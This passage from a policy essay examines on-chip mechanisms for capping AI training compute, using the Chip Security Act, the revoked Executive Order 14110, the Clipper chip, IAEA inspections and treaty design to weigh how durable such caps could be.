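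The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises the narrower objection that location features could make chips less secure. It addresses the 2025 text, which would have required those features in every covered chip. Commerce could now choose audits instead. However, the June amendment explicitly requires a study of new vulnerabilities only as part of the later assessment of stronger mechanisms, and that assessment may come a year after the basic mechanisms become compulsory. It would be safer to do the study before requiring the basic mechanisms.

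In CSET's simulations, described earlier, location checks did better than inspections on cost, but the simulations tested ways to find diverted chips, not whether a cap would hold. Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing power and AI policy, has urged caution about on-chip mechanisms in general. He points out on his own site that a mechanism gives attackers something else to exploit and does nothing about chips already sold without it. He wants proponents to specify the threat before choosing a mechanism, because an ordinary rule for cloud providers may sometimes be enough. That advice applies to the Act, whose drafters had smuggling in mind, so a lawmaker who wanted to limit training would need a different bill.

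### A reporting rule that lasted fifteen months

Governments change too, and a new one can undo the rules it inherits. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to collect reports on the largest AI models and computing clusters. It covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and clusters with a theoretical peak of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. A training run that exceeded Firm A's cap would have crossed the first threshold, but Firm B's 10,000 chips would have been well below the second.

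Commerce proposed a regulation in September 2024 that would have required regular reports. It had not finished the regulation when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The order had lasted less than fifteen months, and chips delivered on the day Biden signed it could easily still be running today.

If Firm A had built its cap to help customers comply with that order, the revocation would have left the fuses unchanged but removed the company's legal reason to keep the cap. Its managers could then have signed a release without the cap.

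A statute is harder to remove, because Congress has to pass a repeal and the president normally has to sign it. But officials can weaken a statute without a repeal. Under the June amendment, the Secretary of Commerce could waive any of the Act's requirements after consulting three other departments and giving Congress 30 days' notice. The Secretary would have to find that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security, and that other export powers have not dealt with competition from foreign chips the Act does not cover. Congress would receive a quantitative analysis but would not have to approve the waiver.

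The waiver also lets the next designer's choices weaken the law. The more chips a foreign maker sold without the mechanism, the more customers American companies would lose, and the better the Secretary's grounds would be for releasing those companies from the rule.

### The Clipper chip

The US government backed its own hardware scheme in the 1990s, but the scheme failed. In April 1993, the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while letting officials with legal authority listen in. The National Security Agency designed the chip's encryption method and kept it secret. Each chip had its own key, which the government split between two agencies. Investigators would need both halves to decrypt a call.

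This was a 2-of-2 rule, but the two agencies were parts of the Commerce and Treasury departments and both answered to the president, so they were closer to one signer than two.

In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use the Clipper chip's encryption while defeating the government's access. Investigators needed a field that the chip attached to each call to identify the call's key, and the receiving chip would not work unless this field looked valid. But the check on the field was only 16 bits long, so someone with an ordinary Clipper-family device could find a false field that passed after about 65,536 attempts. This took around 42 minutes on the equipment Blaze tested, which was too slow for most phone calls but practical for stored messages. A longer check would have required new hardware because the check was part of the chip.

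Blaze's discovery damaged confidence in the scheme, but buyers had already shown little interest. The standard was voluntary for private users, who could get encryption software that gave nobody else a key. Civil-liberties groups objected to the government holding the keys, and manufacturers doubted that foreign customers would buy phones that American officials could tap. Within a few years, the same administration had replaced it with other proposals for access to encrypted data.

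The Clipper chip failed without a hostile successor to end it. It had the government's support, a tamper-resistant circuit and a split key, but customers could choose other products. A training cap differs in that it need not reveal anyone's data, but it has the same weakness unless a rule also covers competing products.

### Agreements between states

A treaty could protect the cap from a change of government in any one country, but it would have to deal with new chip makers, concealed data centres and states that withdraw.

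Shared standards could cover future chip designers. If the major states allowed only chips that met a common standard into large data centres, a new manufacturer would have to include the lock to sell to those centres. The standard would need to specify the rule, the tests for it and the minimum firmware version. Competing companies already develop shared designs, such as Caliptra.

The design should also be open, so that each state's engineers can look for flaws and hidden controls. Clipper is a warning against relying on limited review. The government let a handful of outside experts examine its secret encryption method, and they found no serious weakness in it, but the surrounding system was flawed. Even with an open design, inspectors would need to take apart a sample of finished chips, as Petrie proposes for the off-switch.

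Nuclear safeguards are the usual model for the inspections. States report their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the accounts, apply seals and install cameras. The agency decides how often to check partly by how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. For separated plutonium, it aims to detect a diversion within about a month.

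The same reasoning gives a maximum interval between visits to a data centre. If *N* chips each perform *r* operations a second, they reach a cap of *C* operations after

*T* = *C* ÷ (*N* × *r*).

Inspectors who want to find altered chips before a run passes the cap have to return within that time. At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second per chip and a cap of 10<sup>26</sup>:

| Chips at the site | Longest useful interval between visits |
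|---|---|
| 10,000 | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 days |

Two inspection visits a year would be enough for Firm B, but a site with a million chips would need inspectors, or monitoring equipment they trusted, in the building almost permanently.

The visits should also be hard to predict. Rehman criticises the Chip Security Act for calling only for "periodic" audits, since an operator who knows the date can move incriminating equipment beforehand. The IAEA combines scheduled inspections with short-notice ones.

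Inspections of declared sites do not reveal undeclared ones. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while its declared facilities were under safeguards. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in states that accept it. Inspectors under an AI treaty would need similar powers from the start, along with the inventory of unlocked chips described earlier. They would have the advantage that a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, so they could start counting there.

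### Changing the rule and leaving the treaty

Thresholds will need to change as training methods improve, and a treaty that required every parliament to ratify each change would soon be out of date. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets its members adjust the limits on chemicals it already covers without new ratification. If they cannot reach consensus, they can adopt an adjustment by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The adjustment then binds every member. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

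An AI treaty could use a similar vote to lower the training cap and require unanimity to raise it. The firmware's k-of-n rule would have to match. If the treaty required unanimity but the chips accepted a looser version signed with three of five keys, three keyholders could raise the cap without the other two. If the firmware required more signatures than the treaty required votes, the chips might reject a stricter cap that a lawful majority had approved.

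States can also withdraw from a treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows this with three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003. Three months is a long time in AI, enough for a cluster of 100,000 chips to complete three runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, although each run would still be within the cap if the lock held. The notice period would mainly help the other states, which could inspect the chips again and stop new shipments.

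Whether a state's chips keep running after it leaves the treaty depends on who issues their operating licences. If several states must approve each licence, the chips stop when their current licences run out, unless the departing state has learned to defeat the lock. But Aarne and Petrie's safeguard against political abuse, under which any one major state can license a chip, would let a departing major state license its own. Negotiators would have to choose between protecting states from being cut off unfairly and being able to stop a departing state's chips. I expect major states to insist on the power to license their own chips, in which case a cap would bind them only while they wished to remain members.

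### The objection about power

Whoever captured a body that could stop the world's AI chips would gain that power themselves. This risk is a serious objection to a global licensing authority, but a much weaker one to inspection. The IAEA can report a violation to its member states and to the UN Security Council, but it cannot switch off a reactor. An AI inspectorate could work the same way, holding no signing keys and issuing no licences.

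Where a treaty does need licences, one body could write the standard, another could inspect, and several states could hold the keys, with a public record of every rule they approve. The division has to be real, however, and Clipper's division between two agencies persuaded few critics. A high threshold would also limit the number of people affected. At the rental price used earlier, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations costs about $205 million, so a cap at that level would not affect most companies or any ordinary user.

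These measures still favor whoever is already ahead. A developer that trained a model above the cap before the treaty took effect would keep it, and everyone else would be forbidden to train one. Countries that make no chips might also have little say in the rules. A treaty could restrict the use of existing models above the cap and give those countries votes, but the states with the most to lose would have to agree to this.

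Making the constraints more durable means giving their enforcer more power. An inspectorate with no control over the chips is safer to create, but if a government decides to break the rules openly, the inspectorate can only report it. A licensing system could stop that government's chips, but it could also be misused to stop anyone else's. Inspection is the better choice for a first agreement because states could set it up with existing hardware and abandon it without leaving a global off-switch behind.

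### Whether the lock would arrive in time

The Chip Security Act's deadlines are short by the standards of chip design. If the December bill kept the June timetable and became law at the end of 2026, the latest dates would be:

| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| Commerce reports on possible mechanisms | July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes regulations | September 2027 |
| The basic requirement takes effect | December 2027 |
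| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | December 2028 |
| Commerce requires stronger mechanisms, if it chooses to | December 2030 |

The basic requirement has to use techniques that were feasible when the Act became law, and the Act does not direct Commerce to demand location checks that need physical changes to the chip. Companies would therefore probably meet the requirement through audits, company statements and software. The assessment of stronger measures would be due a few weeks before a new presidential term begins in January 2029, so an administration that had no part in passing the law would probably decide whether to act on it.

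A hardware cap would take longer. The earlier estimate was 18 months to four years for development and about four more years for wide deployment. If work started at the end of 2026, the first chips would arrive between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, and wide coverage would follow between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. One new presidential term would begin even on the faster schedule, and two would begin on the slower one.

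It also includes several generations of chips. Suppose the first capped chip went on sale in mid-2028 and its successor followed a year later. By the earlier estimate of useful life, the first chip would stop mattering for frontier training roughly between early 2032 and mid-2033. Capped chips would only then be becoming widespread. With a new generation every year, designers would have to include the cap in 2029, 2030, 2031 and 2032 as well, and a single generation without it would give developers uncapped chips to switch to.
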